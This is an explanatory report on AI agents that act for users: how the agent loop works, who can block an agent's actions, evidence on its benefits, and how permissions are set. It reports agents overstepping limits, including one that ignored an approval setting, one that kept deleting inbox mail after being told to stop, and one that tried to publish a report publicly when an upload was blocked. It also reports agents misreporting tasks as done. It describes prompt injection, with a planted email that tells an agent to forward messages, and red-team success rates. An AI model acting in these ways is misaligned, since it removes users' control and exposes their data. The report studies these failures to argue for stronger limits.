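# AI agents that act for users, and who controls what they may access

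## What is an AI agent that acts for a user, and who can stop it?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a person's goal by taking steps itself, such as opening web pages, clicking, filling in forms or calling other programs. People use agents to compare prices, book travel, write emails and cancel subscriptions. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) write that workable agents arrived in late 2025. Before then, they say, agents were so poor at web tasks that there was little reason to ask whether agents should be doing them. In their view, the main obstacle now is that other companies may not let an agent reach the pages and accounts its user wants.

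Every task an agent does for a user involves at least three parties. The user sets the goal. The operator is the company that runs the agent and offers it to users, such as Meta or OpenAI. The platform is the website, app or bank that holds what the agent is trying to reach. Other companies, such as search engines and firms that screen web traffic, usually sit between the user and the platform. An intermediary is any party that can pass on, alter or withhold what the user is looking for, so the operator is one too.

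### How an agent works

A chatbot takes a question and returns text. An agent's software repeatedly feeds the model's output, and the results of that output, back to the model until some condition ends the loop. *Harnesses & the Agent Loop*, a teaching page from Florida Atlantic University, treats this loop as the entire difference between the two.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and a shopping agent works in much the same way. The software first assembles a prompt, which is the text the model will read, from the user's request, some standing instructions, and a list of tools with a description of each. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as web search, email or payment. The model reads the prompt and either writes a message to the user or asks to call a tool. If it asks for a tool, the software runs the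 tool, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can set off hundreds of calls. The cycle stops when the model writes a message instead of making another call. The message may be an answer or a question.

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes a user who asks Claude, the company's model, to file the receipts from a business trip. Claude transcribes each photo, pulls out the amount and the vendor, and submits the expense. Then the employer's system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. Claude has no information about the cap, so it might stop and ask whether to fetch the expense policy from the shared drive. A fixed script would have failed at that point. However, agents still misjudge when to stop and ask, and Anthropic counts this among the harder unsolved problems in building them.

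The model can act on a website only by writing a request. The surrounding software, which engineers call the harness, then executes or refuses it. Whoever writes the harness can therefore block actions even if the model behaves badly. For example, the model cannot make a payment if the harness gives it no payment tool.

The same design has a weakness, because whatever a tool returns goes into the prompt alongside the user's instructions. In an attack called prompt injection, an outsider plants text in a page, message or file in the hope that the model will take it for an order from its user. In Anthropic's example, an agent is searching an inbox, and one of the emails tells it to ignore its earlier instructions and forward the last ten messages to a stranger. Anthropic trains its models to recognise such text and monitors for attacks, but says that even together these defences don't guarantee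 protection. Telling the agent to be careful is a weaker defence still. In *The Agent Access Model*, a design published on the blog of the network company Cloudflare, Silverlock writes, "A boundary you can talk your way past is not a boundary." He wants the limits enforced in the harness and on the network, where text cannot change them.

### Agents and crawlers

Website owners dealt with automated visitors long before AI agents existed. Many of these were crawlers, programs that collect pages in bulk for a search index or for training AI models. An owner can ask crawlers to keep out by listing them in robots.txt, a small file on the site. The file cannot stop a program that ignores it, but Pattison and colleagues report that most scrapers (programs that copy content from pages) respect it.

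A crawler works at a scale no person could match by hand, and it works for the company that sent it. An agent can work at that scale too, but its operator can also limit it to things its user could have done alone with enough time. Pattison and colleagues, who argue for wider agent access, base much of their case on this difference. They also concede that the difference blurs in practice, since an agent choosing a restaurant may scrape reviews from many sites. Website operators can find it hard to tell agents from crawlers, and *Why Some Websites Are Blocking AI Agents From Accessing The Web* (Parvez, 2026) lists mistaken identity as a cause of blocks, along with security and deliberate refusal.

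### Three routes to a website

Some agents work inside the user's own browser, such as the assistant in Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) says the assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Only the browser on the user's machine exchanges data with a shop's website. United Nations University's *Perplexity Comet* warns that other systems treat the agent's actions as the user's own, because the browser carries the user's logged-in sessions. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, can also control a browser in which the user has already signed in. People who install OpenClaw themselves are almost their own operators, although they usually still rely on a company for the model.

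A cloud-hosted agent runs on its operator's computers, so websites receive its requests from the operator's machine, not the user's. Meta's Muse works this way, with a dedicated virtual machine in Meta's cloud and a browser the user can watch. Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent* describes it as modelled on OpenClaw. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) lists a free tier and plans at $20 and $100 a month. OpenAI followed on 29 September 2026 with dots, each with its own cloud computer. Fried (2026), in *Meet OpenAI's "dots"*, notes that OpenAI offered them first to Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers, while Meta targeted its billions of existing users from the start. xAI's bot also runs in the cloud, and access to the user's Mac or Windows computer is a separate capability.

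The third route is a programming interface, which many services provide so that software can use them without going through web pages. An agent can use it if the service agrees, usually through OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorize one service to act on another without sharing a password. The agent's software sends the user to the other service's own login page, where the user signs in, sees what the agent is asking for, and agrees or declines. If the user agrees, the service issues a token, a digital key that works only for the operations listed in the request, known as its scope. Microsoft's *Understanding delegated access* gives the example of an app that asks to read recent mail; the app would need to make a further request to send mail.

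Most consumer products combine the routes. Muse both browses and connects to apps. A dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to the Japanese edition of OpenAI's launch announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026).

The choice of route also matters legally. Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal law against unauthorised computer access. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that Amazon was unlikely to win on that claim, largely because Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) infers that agents which do not use the customer's computer as a relay carry more risk. That would include cloud-hosted agents such as Muse and dots, though the court did not rule on them.

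### One errand, layer by layer

Suppose a user types: compare this pair of headphones at five shops, check that my bank balance covers it, and buy the cheapest.

The user sets some limits before the agent does anything. In ChatGPT, for instance, the user can have the agent ask every time it uses a connected app, let it read freely but ask before making any change, or let it take low-risk actions without asking. For some apps, the user can also allow everything. If a user lets the agent read their bank account but not move money, the agent is not allowed to make a transfer from savings, even if one seems sensible partway through the errand.

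The operator can also stop the agent, because its own rules apply on top of the user's choices. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that a saved approval does not override the company's safety protections, and that ChatGPT may deny a sensitive action when the user might have expected a prompt. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), a separate agent called the Sentinel must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet. The operator can change a task without refusing any of it, since it writes the standing instructions and picks the search tool.

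If the agent runs on the user's own device, the makers of the operating system and the browser also have some control over it. They decide whether one program may read the screen or control another program, and which extensions the browser accepts. With a cloud-hosted agent, the operator mostly has this control because it supplies both the computer and the browser.

The agent then has to find the five shops. Unless the user named them, it depends on a search index, the database behind a search engine. If the company that runs the index drops a shop or ranks it on the fourth page, it in effect removes that shop from the comparison, and no error message appears.

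Network security firms can block an agent before it reaches a shop's site. Many sites pay a company such as Cloudflare to screen visitors, or use its free service, Turnstile. Such screening has traditionally looked for signs of automation by checking the text a browser or bot sends to identify itself, the reputation of its network address, and whether it requests pages faster than a person could click. An agent in the user's browser shows fewer of these signs than one in a data centre. A shop may lose a willing buyer this way without anyone there having considered whether to admit agents that act for customers.

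Finally, the platforms themselves can stop an agent. A shop can forbid automated access in its terms, demand proof that the visitor is human, or close an account. Pattison and colleagues also accuse platforms of secretly degrading agents' access, which is harder for a user to notice than a block. A bank can decline to offer a programming interface, or offer one that covers balances but not payments. Whether a shop or bank can reliably tell whom an agent is acting for is a separate technical problem.

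Suppose four of the five shops answer, the balance is sufficient, and shop 2 is the cheapest. Muse would check with the user before buying. It can then pay with a one-time card number from Link, a payment service built by Stripe, so the shop never receives the real card details. The card company can still decline the charge, as it can for any shopper.

### The rule behind the vetoes

An action succeeds only if it lies in the intersection of four sets: what the user is entitled to do, what the user has granted to the agent, what the operator allows, and what the platform admits. In symbols, an action *a* goes through only if

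*a* ∈ *Entitled* ∩ *Granted* ∩ *Allowed* ∩ *Admitted*.

Each party can block an action by removing it from one set, but no party can allow an action on its own. When an intermediary such as a security firm turns an agent away, it narrows what the platform admits, usually on the platform's behalf.

In this version of the errand, a fourth shop blocks automated visitors, and the user has given the agent read-only access to the bank.

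| Step | User entitled | User granted | Operator allows | Platform admits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the price at shop 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes | succeeds |
| Read the price at shop 4 | yes | yes | yes | no | fails |
| Read the bank balance | yes | yes | yes | yes | succeeds |
| Move money from savings | yes | no | yes | yes | fails |
| Buy at shop 2 | yes | yes, once the user approves | yes | yes | succeeds |

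The idea is older than AI agents. Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* explains it to programmers with a diagram of two overlapping circles, one for what the user may do and one for what the app may do. The app can do only what falls inside both. In an example from Microsoft's *Permissions overview*, an app with permission to read all files on behalf of a man named Tom can still read only the files that Tom could open himself. Silverlock applies the same logic to agents inside companies. His system limits an agent to what is allowed by all three of the approved task description, the authority of the person who started the task and the authority of the agent service, and then applies the data owner's policy. The agent may ask for less than this limit, but anything more needs a newly authorised task.

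Inside a company, one administrator can usually settle a conflict between these layers. Microsoft, for example, gives administrators the final say over which permissions employees may approve for themselves. On the open web nobody has that authority, and the shop, the operator and the customer may want different things. The shop's rules also tend to determine both the first set and the last, which makes the two easy to confuse. They differ when a shop serves a person but turns away that person's agent. The Amazon case arose from this difference. In March 2026 a district court barred Comet's assistant from Amazon's site because Amazon had not authorised it, regardless of what Amazon's customers had permitted. The appeals court lifted that order in August, but it left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service by other legal means.

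The rule describes what happens and leaves open who ought to hold which veto. In the rule, "admits" means lets through in practice, whether or not the platform consents. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not welcome in the store, but Perplexity declined to send the identifying text that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. A platform cannot use its veto against an agent it cannot recognise. Pattison and colleagues describe an arms race over this, in which new defences are soon circumvented.

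The other qualification is that the four sets cover only refusals, and an intermediary can change the outcome without refusing anything. If the search index had left out a sixth shop with a lower price, every step in the table would look the same, but the user would have paid more than necessary.

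## Do agents widen what ordinary people can find out and do?

The headphone errand assumed that the user had a competent agent and knew how to use it. Such users could gain a lot. Pattison and colleagues expect agents to save people time by searching and comparing across many sites. Their bigger hope is that agents will give ordinary users the kind of help that mainly wealthy people now buy from lawyers, brokers, consultants and personal assistants. An agent could challenge an unfair charge, take on a complicated administrative task or make it easier to switch to a rival service. Agents might even discover that many customers share a grievance and coordinate a complaint. They could also translate, explain official letters in plain language and help people use badly designed websites.

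Pattison and colleagues argue for these benefits but do not measure them. Existing measurements are patchy. Some come from chatbots, which advise but do not act, and many come from models that companies have since replaced.

### What people ask agents to do

Comet, Perplexity's browser, provides an unusually large record of how people use web agents. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) analysed its use between July and October 2025. Five of the paper's six authors work for Perplexity. The paper classified every agent request from 100,000 randomly chosen users and found that 55% were for personal purposes. Coursework made up 13% of requests, shopping for goods 9% and managing accounts 7%. The most common single task was help with exercises. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2025) found a similar pattern in chatbot use.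 In the browsing records of over 200,000 US households, people tended to use ChatGPT for things like education and job searches, not leisure.

Yang and colleagues have no categories for legal help, complaints, translation or public benefits. Some refund requests may fall under "manage orders" and others under "Other", but the data contain little information about the more ambitious uses.

The five most popular websites accounted for 97% of the music requests but only 28% of the requests to manage accounts. An agent therefore needs permission from only a handful of companies to play music, but from a great many to manage a person's accounts.

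### Forms and awkward software

Current agents can fill in a simple form. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) reports a February 2026 test in which browser agents answered online surveys. The agents from Anthropic and Perplexity each completed nine attempts out of ten. With evasive instructions, completions fell to three for Anthropic's agent and two for Perplexity's, because the agents recognized that authentic responses mattered. A survey accepts any plausible answer, but an application for a benefit or a refund needs true facts about the applicant, and one wrong entry can get it rejected.

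People who find ordinary software hard to use may have the most to gain from agents. Blind users typically rely on a screen reader, which reads aloud what is on the screen as they move through it by keyboard, one item at a time. Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Are We There Yet?*, gave eight blind people an agent running on GPT-5 for three weeks of everyday computer use. The participants issued 1,258 commands in 12 desktop applications, mostly office programs such as Word and Excel. The agent fully completed 52.5% of the commands. It partly completed another 34%, getting through about two-thirds of the required steps on average before failing. It did well on commands that matched a visible control, such as inserting a table or changing a font, but worse when the right option was inside a further menu.

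In one case, a participant wanted custom margins in Word, and the agent wrongly reported that Word had no such option. A sighted user could have checked at a glance, but a blind user has to either believe the agent or search with a screen reader, which is the work the agent was supposed to save. *Morae* (2025), a one-week field study with four blind or low-vision people, used a separate label for tasks that an agent wrongly reported as done.

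Some of Kodandaram's participants kept the agent away from banking, passwords and personal documents, so the success rate covers only the tasks they were willing to hand over. The rate also comes from desktop programs and a 2025 model, so it can't be taken as the rate for a late-2026 agent on the web. *"Zooming In" on Agentic Web Browsers as Assistive Technologies* (2026) covers web tasks, including a form on a public-administration site, but has only one participant, a computer engineer.

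### Good advice that goes astray

*CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a 2026 poll by the health-policy organisation KFF in which 32% of US adults said they had used chatbots for health information. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was wanting to look something up before deciding whether to see a healthcare provider.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model helps with that decision. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common medical problems and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions a patient should consider. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups each used a different model, and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a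 search engine or a website they trusted, often the National Health Service's.

When the models received the full scenarios directly, with no participant involved, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs. Participants using the models chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group, while the models alone averaged 56.3%.

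The transcripts show where the knowledge got lost.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Part of the drop happened because participants left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the opening message described only some of them. But more of the loss came later, after the model had named a right answer. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, only about a third of them correct, and participants were poor at choosing among them. Users of Command R+, which searches the web before it answers, did no better than the rest.

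Some participants could not tell that the advice they received was wrong. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room and had no second answer to compare that with.

Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024, and models have improved since. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models on patients' questions about breathing problems, and GPT-5.5 did best. All three answered many questions accurately and safely but still made major safety errors, especially in urgent cases. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's consumer health tool rated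 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were, though it recognised classic ones such as stroke. A reply, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), attributes some of the measured failure to how such tests are set up.

None of these newer tests had lay people make the decision with the model's help, and Bean and colleagues found that tests without people predict little about results with them. When they replaced their participants with a model playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. How much of the gap a 2026 model would close is therefore unknown.

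Prior knowledge seems to help a lot. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial of 68 medical students, in which those with a model reached the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without. The two trials used different cases, so the comparison is loose, but a student several years into a medical degree has a better idea than someone without medical training of which details to mention and which suggestions to take seriously.

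### From advice to action

Agents differ from chatbots in the areas where Bean's participants had trouble. An agent can look up facts that the user forgot to mention, if the user has given it access to the records, and it can act on its conclusions instead of only suggesting what to do. A chatbot trial cannot show how much of the lost knowledge this would recover. It also cannot show how much damage an agent's mistakes would do, because a user can catch a chatbot's mistake before acting on it, while an agent may act before the user can check.

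*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI that gives advice with one that acts for the user, using the same model for both. In the study, 243 people played a trading game in groups of three. Each player held coloured chips with private values and earned a bonus for trading well. In one game an AI "advisor" recommended each move, in another a "coach" commented on the player's planned move, and in another a "delegate" made moves that the player could not veto. Players could also ignore the AI and act alone.

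The players liked the advisor best but gained most with the delegate. Groups with the advisor did about as well as groups without AI in an earlier experiment. The delegates also helped players who were not using them, by proposing trades that left both sides better off. Roughly half of the delegates' advantage went to these non-users.

The evidence is only suggestive, because the group gain over the all-human groups was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.10). The agent also didn't have to learn what its user valued, which is a hard part of the job, because the software already contained the exact value of every chip to its user. Bean's participants had to put their situation into words, and often failed.

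### Who has an agent, and who can use it

The price of a basic agent has fallen quickly. When Comet launched in July 2025, it was available to people paying $200 a month and some people on a waiting list. Subscribers paying $20 a month began to get access in August, and by 2 October it was open to everyone. Meta's Muse had a free tier from the start, though its better plans cost money.

Although prices had fallen, agent users were still not a cross-section of the public three weeks after Comet's general release, when Yang and colleagues stopped counting. People in digital technology made up 28% of the agent's users. Together with people in academia, finance, marketing and entrepreneurship, they made up over 70%. Use was higher in countries with higher incomes and more years of schooling. The average user from the July launch made nine times as many agent requests as the average user who joined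 in October.

The first users of most new products are enthusiasts, so these figures may reflect who was using agents in 2025 more than anything about agents themselves. But according to the literature review in *How are AI agents used?* (2026), the link with national income also appears in data on Claude and ChatGPT, though most such research covers US platforms and little covers Chinese ones.

People who have an agent may also struggle to use it. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) watched 31 people try two early agents, Manus and OpenAI's Operator. The participants were generally impressed but had serious difficulties, partly because the agents' abilities did not match what they expected. Both products have changed since then, so the study is a poor guide to how hard agents are to use today.

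Users' enthusiasm is weak evidence of benefit. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), by researchers at Google and the firm Gemic, studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. The users felt that AI let them do more, and this feeling often outweighed their worries about accuracy. Independent checks may be unavailable. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found no third-party testing and no published benchmark results for Comet.

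### Stronger and weaker agents

Even if everybody had an agent, some people would have better ones. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested what happens in that case. In December 2025 the company gave 69 of its employees $100 each and had Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for them. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes, and the agents then haggled on the office messaging system without consulting anyone. In the market whose deals were real, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods, including a snowboard identical to one its buyer already owned.

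Anthropic also ran copies of the market in which each participant had an even chance of getting the company's strongest model at the time, Opus 4.5, or its smallest, Haiku 4.5. For the same item, sellers with Opus earned $2.68 more than sellers with Haiku, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less than buyers with Haiku. The median price was $12. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was.

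The participants did not notice the difference between the two models' deals. On a seven-point scale with "fair" in the middle, they rated the Opus deals 4.05 on average and the Haiku deals 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and 11 of them preferred the deals Haiku got them. This suggests that users may not switch away from a bad agent, because they may not realize it is bad.

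The sample was small and friendly, and Anthropic sells both models, so it benefits if people believe the more expensive one is worth the money. But the company assigned the models at random, which makes it hard to attribute the price gap to differences between the people.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues found gaps in the same direction when older models bargained in simulations (*The Automated but Risky Game*, 2025). Weak buyer agents paid 1–2% more than a strong one against the same strong seller. Weak seller agents earned 7–14% less. The average sale was about $1.4 million, so houses must dominate these figures, and the gaps may not be the same for groceries.

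The seller agent's model affected the discount more than the buyer agent's did. Changing the buyer's model moved the discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was selling, while changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was buying. If newer models behave the same way, a shop may gain more from upgrading its agent than a customer does.

Some weaker agents also made mistakes no user would think to check for. They told the seller their budget early, then accepted a price above the one listed. Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest of the nine main models tested, had an over-budget rate of nearly 12%, compared with about 2% for GPT-4.1. The problem was worse when the budget was small.

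Imas, Lee and Misra, in *Agentic Interactions* (2026), studied how differences between users affect the deals their agents make. Participants wrote instructions for agents that bargained over a used Toyota. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could find a similar car for $22,000, which left $4,000 to divide. Everyone had the same goal and could rehearse as often as they liked, but the results varied at least as much as when people bargained in person. Personal characteristics such as gender and personality explained about 17% of the variation. The agents had no information about these characteristics, which affected the results through the instructions people wrote. Imas and colleagues call the ability to write good instructions "machine fluency" and suggest that it could become a new source of inequality.

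Imas et al. also found that better models made little difference. Anthropic, by contrast, found that the model mattered and that telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect. The set-ups may explain the difference. Imas's participants had to write a bargaining strategy themselves, whereas Anthropic's only had to answer Claude's questions, which may have made differences in their skill matter less. If that is right, an operator can help people who are bad at writing instructions by having the agent interview them first, but this would not help people who can only afford the weaker model.

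### Compared with what?

Pattison and colleagues respond to worries about unequal agents by pointing out that access to help is already very unequal. Some people have a lawyer, a broker and an assistant, but most have none of them. A mediocre agent may be a large improvement for someone without such help, even if a richer neighbour has a better one.

This argument is convincing for some tasks but not others. If an agent finds a bus timetable or fills in a form correctly, its user is usually no worse off because someone else has a better agent. But when two sides bargain over a fixed sum, one side's gain is the other's loss. If a shop replaced its posted price with a negotiating agent stronger than the customer's own, the customer could end up worse off than before agents existed. Project Deal falls in between. The people with Haiku got worse prices, but they also sold things they might not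 have sold otherwise.

AI does not always do better than existing help, either. In a study by Bean and colleagues, the control group had only the search engines and public websites they would have used anyway, yet they named relevant conditions more often than the people with chatbots. Where a public body already explains something well and for free, an agent has to improve on a good alternative. It has much less to improve on with disputed charges and refunds, which many people would otherwise give up on. A trial of agents on such tasks would need the same kind of control group, and the companies involved would have to give the agents access.

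## Who sets an agent's permissions over a person's accounts and files?

The user and the operator decide what an agent may try to do before any shop or bank decides whether to admit it. The user connects the accounts and picks the settings, but the operator decides which settings exist and what the defaults are. The operator also often supplies a second AI model that approves actions in the user's place.

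### Ways of giving permission

The simplest arrangement is for the user to approve each action. When the agent proposes to send an email, for example, the software shows a card describing the action, and the user clicks allow or deny. With a standing grant, the user answers once and the software applies that answer to later actions. According to OpenAI, a single card in ChatGPT can offer both options, with one button for the current action and another, "Always allow", that also covers later ones.

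ChatGPT's settings do not change the access a user granted when connecting an account. If someone lets ChatGPT read and send their mail and later switches it to "Always ask", that setting changes only when ChatGPT asks for approval. The mail company still lets ChatGPT read and send mail until the user disconnects the account.

Users who never open the settings get the operator's defaults. OpenAI describes "Allow low-risk actions" as the level that applies when no other policy overrides it. OpenAI also decides which actions count as low-risk. Its examples of actions that may need more review include sending a message, deleting a file, making a purchase and sharing health information.

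Employers add their own rules. OpenAI lets workspace administrators control who may use an app, what the app may do and when ChatGPT asks before acting. Employees in those workspaces don't get the "Always allow" button. For agents that one employee builds for others, OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* says that actions that change data need human approval by default, but that the builder can change this. An employee may therefore be using an agent whose approval rules were set by a colleague.

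Finally, a second AI model can approve the agent's actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes this system in the company's programming agent. The second model, a classifier, checks whether each proposed action is irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Safe actions go ahead. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for another way or asks the user, and after three blocks in a row the software returns to manual approval. Anthropic made this the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026. In October it announced the same default for most Claude apps. Meta's Sentinel similarly checks what Muse sends to the internet.

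### What users can inspect, change and revoke

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They opened new accounts, gave each agent access to a Gmail account or a folder if it had a setting for that, and assigned it tasks under every available setting. Then they revoked the access and checked whether the agent could still get in. The table combines their results with OpenAI's later help page for ChatGPT. Claude Cowork is Anthropic's desktop agent for working with files.

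| Agent | What the user can set | Who approves actions | What the user can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with connected apps (September) | Up to four levels, separately for each account | The user, or the software for low-risk actions | Any setting; access itself only by disconnecting |
| Claude chatbot with connected apps (June) | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" | The user, sometimes an AI reviewer | Any setting, but not the AI review |
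| Claude Cowork (June) | Access to a folder, when Claude asks | The user | Nothing in old sessions; new ones start without access |
| Codex (June) | Approval mode for the whole session | The user, or an AI reviewer if switched on | The AI review, at any time |

The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though drafts were set to "Needs approval". The browser's log showed that Claude had marked the request as needing no approval. When Michael and Roesner asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their prompt. The harm was small because a draft goes nowhere until somebody sends it, but the setting did not work as labelled, and users could not switch the behaviour off without giving up the tool. Michael and Roesner reproduced the behaviour at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July.

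They had even less control over ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser for which they could not set any permissions. The agent opened Gmail without asking for permission, which it needed in an ordinary chat. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* lists some protections, including confirmations before high-impact actions and a "watch mode" in which the user must supervise the agent on certain sites. OpenAI chooses which actions and sites these protections cover.

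The permission options also change quickly. In June, Michael and Roesner found no way to approve ChatGPT's app actions in advance. By September, OpenAI was letting some users do so.

Users of OpenAI's dots can write their own rules, and OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also lists a separate check before a dot acts. Some steps still need a person's approval. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that the price of a television its owner bought has dropped by $300, but it starts the refund request only after the owner approves. Purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet also need approval, according to Ortiz's *Dots opens up* (2026), which adds that dots can now sign in to websites with a password manager. This lets dots use sites that lack programming interfaces, but a password doesn't limit what an agent can do once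 signed in. The agent can try anything on the site that its user could do, unless the operator's software or the site stops it.

### Why an agent needs limits

Prompt injection is the best-measured danger. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs, a firm commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each against agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. In real use, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or theft of private data.

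| Agent | Attacks that succeeded with an AI reviewer | Attacks that succeeded without one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (three Claude models) | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

These rates are low for Claude, and the AI reviewer cut the rate for Codex by more than two-thirds. But Anthropic paid for the test, and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer before Anthropic published the results. The testers also left out the protections built into each company's own browser extension. Where no attack succeeded, the true rate could still be above zero. If the 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would put the true rate below about 0.4%, with 95% confidence. But the attempts were repeats of only 72 scenarios, and counting each scenario once raises that limit to about 4%. Real attackers can also keep adjusting an attack until it works, and Michael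 and Roesner cite research in which such attacks got past AI reviewers.

How much an attacker can steal or break with an injected instruction depends on what the agent can access. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that designers often give agents unrestricted access to data and tools, including ones the task does not require. Its example is a malicious or badly written travel tool that tells an agent to include the user's passport number when booking a domestic flight. Because the agent has the number, it may hand it over.

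Agents also make mistakes when no one is attacking them. Michael and Roesner cite, among other incidents, a September 2026 *Guardian* report that Muse gave out a user's home address without permission, which sent a buyer to his house. Anthropic describes an employee who asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records. Claude chose a role with full administrative control over the account, and the reviewer caught the mismatch.

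The standard remedy is least privilege, a long-established principle of computer security under which each program gets only the access its task requires. This limits what an agent can do if it is fooled, though it doesn't stop the agent from being fooled. For example, an agent that can read only one folder cannot leak files from the others.

### Code that blocks and models that judge

Operators can enforce a limit deterministically, using code in the harness that applies a fixed rule, so the same action always gets the same result. They can instead rely on a model's judgement, either by instructing the agent itself or by having a second model review its actions.

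Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who relied on telling an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to. A harness that withheld the delete tool until she clicked a button would have prevented the deletions.

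For a fuller example, suppose a tenant wants an agent to answer email but never to pass anything on to a new address. For each email thread, let *T* be the set of addresses already on it when the agent starts work. The software checks every outgoing message *m*, including anyone copied in, and sends it only if

*recipients*(*m*) ⊆ *T*.

The code lets the agent send a message only to people already on the thread. If the landlord writes to ask when a plumber can visit, the code allows the agent's reply. Suppose another email contains planted text telling the agent to forward the tenancy agreement to a stranger. Even if the model follows that instruction and calls the send tool, the code blocks the message because the stranger isn't on the thread.

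| What the agent tries to do | All recipients in *T*? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to the landlord about the plumber | yes | sends |
| Forward the tenancy agreement to a stranger | no | blocked |
| Forward the agreement to the tenant's new lawyer | no | blocked, though the tenant wants it |
| Reply to a stranger's own email with private details | yes | sends, though the tenant would object |

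The last two rows show where the rule fails. The rule treats a lawyer the same as a thief, so the tenant has to add the lawyer's address by hand, on a screen the agent cannot operate. It also lets the agent reply to a stranger who writes to the tenant, using any information it has, because the stranger is already on that thread. A stricter rule would allow replies only to saved contacts and would stop the agent from using other threads or files when it writes them.

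The rule also covers only email. An agent that cannot forward a document may still be able to share it through a cloud drive. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee described refusing several permission requests, after which the agent tried another approach. The interviewee could not tell whether it was still staying within the limit they had meant to set. Similarly, when an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. A rule about one tool would not have prevented this, but the reviewer understood what the report was and stopped it.

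The two methods can be combined, as OpenAI does for the persistent agents it runs internally. A sandbox, a sealed-off environment enforced by code, limits what the agent can reach, and an AI reviewer also checks its actions. Combining the methods can also reintroduce the model's errors. Yan built software that enforces plain-language rules such as "never delete anything". A model labels what each tool does, and code applies the rules. In simulations, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered because the model had mislabelled them. For some of the hardest tools, the labels changed from one run to the next.

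### What the research systems offer

Michael and Roesner also compared 21 research proposals and prototypes that let individual users have their own permission policies.

| Question | Range of answers |
|---|---|
| How does the user state a policy? | Not at all, in plain language, with security labels, from a fixed list such as "always, once, never", as structured rules, or as a full program |
| How does the software turn that into internal rules? | An AI predicts them from the request or context, an AI translates the user's words, ordinary code translates them, or the software uses them exactly as written |
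| What enforces the rules? | Nothing beyond the agent's own compliance, an outside tool, an AI reviewer, code that an AI writes, ordinary code, or the user's own decision each time |

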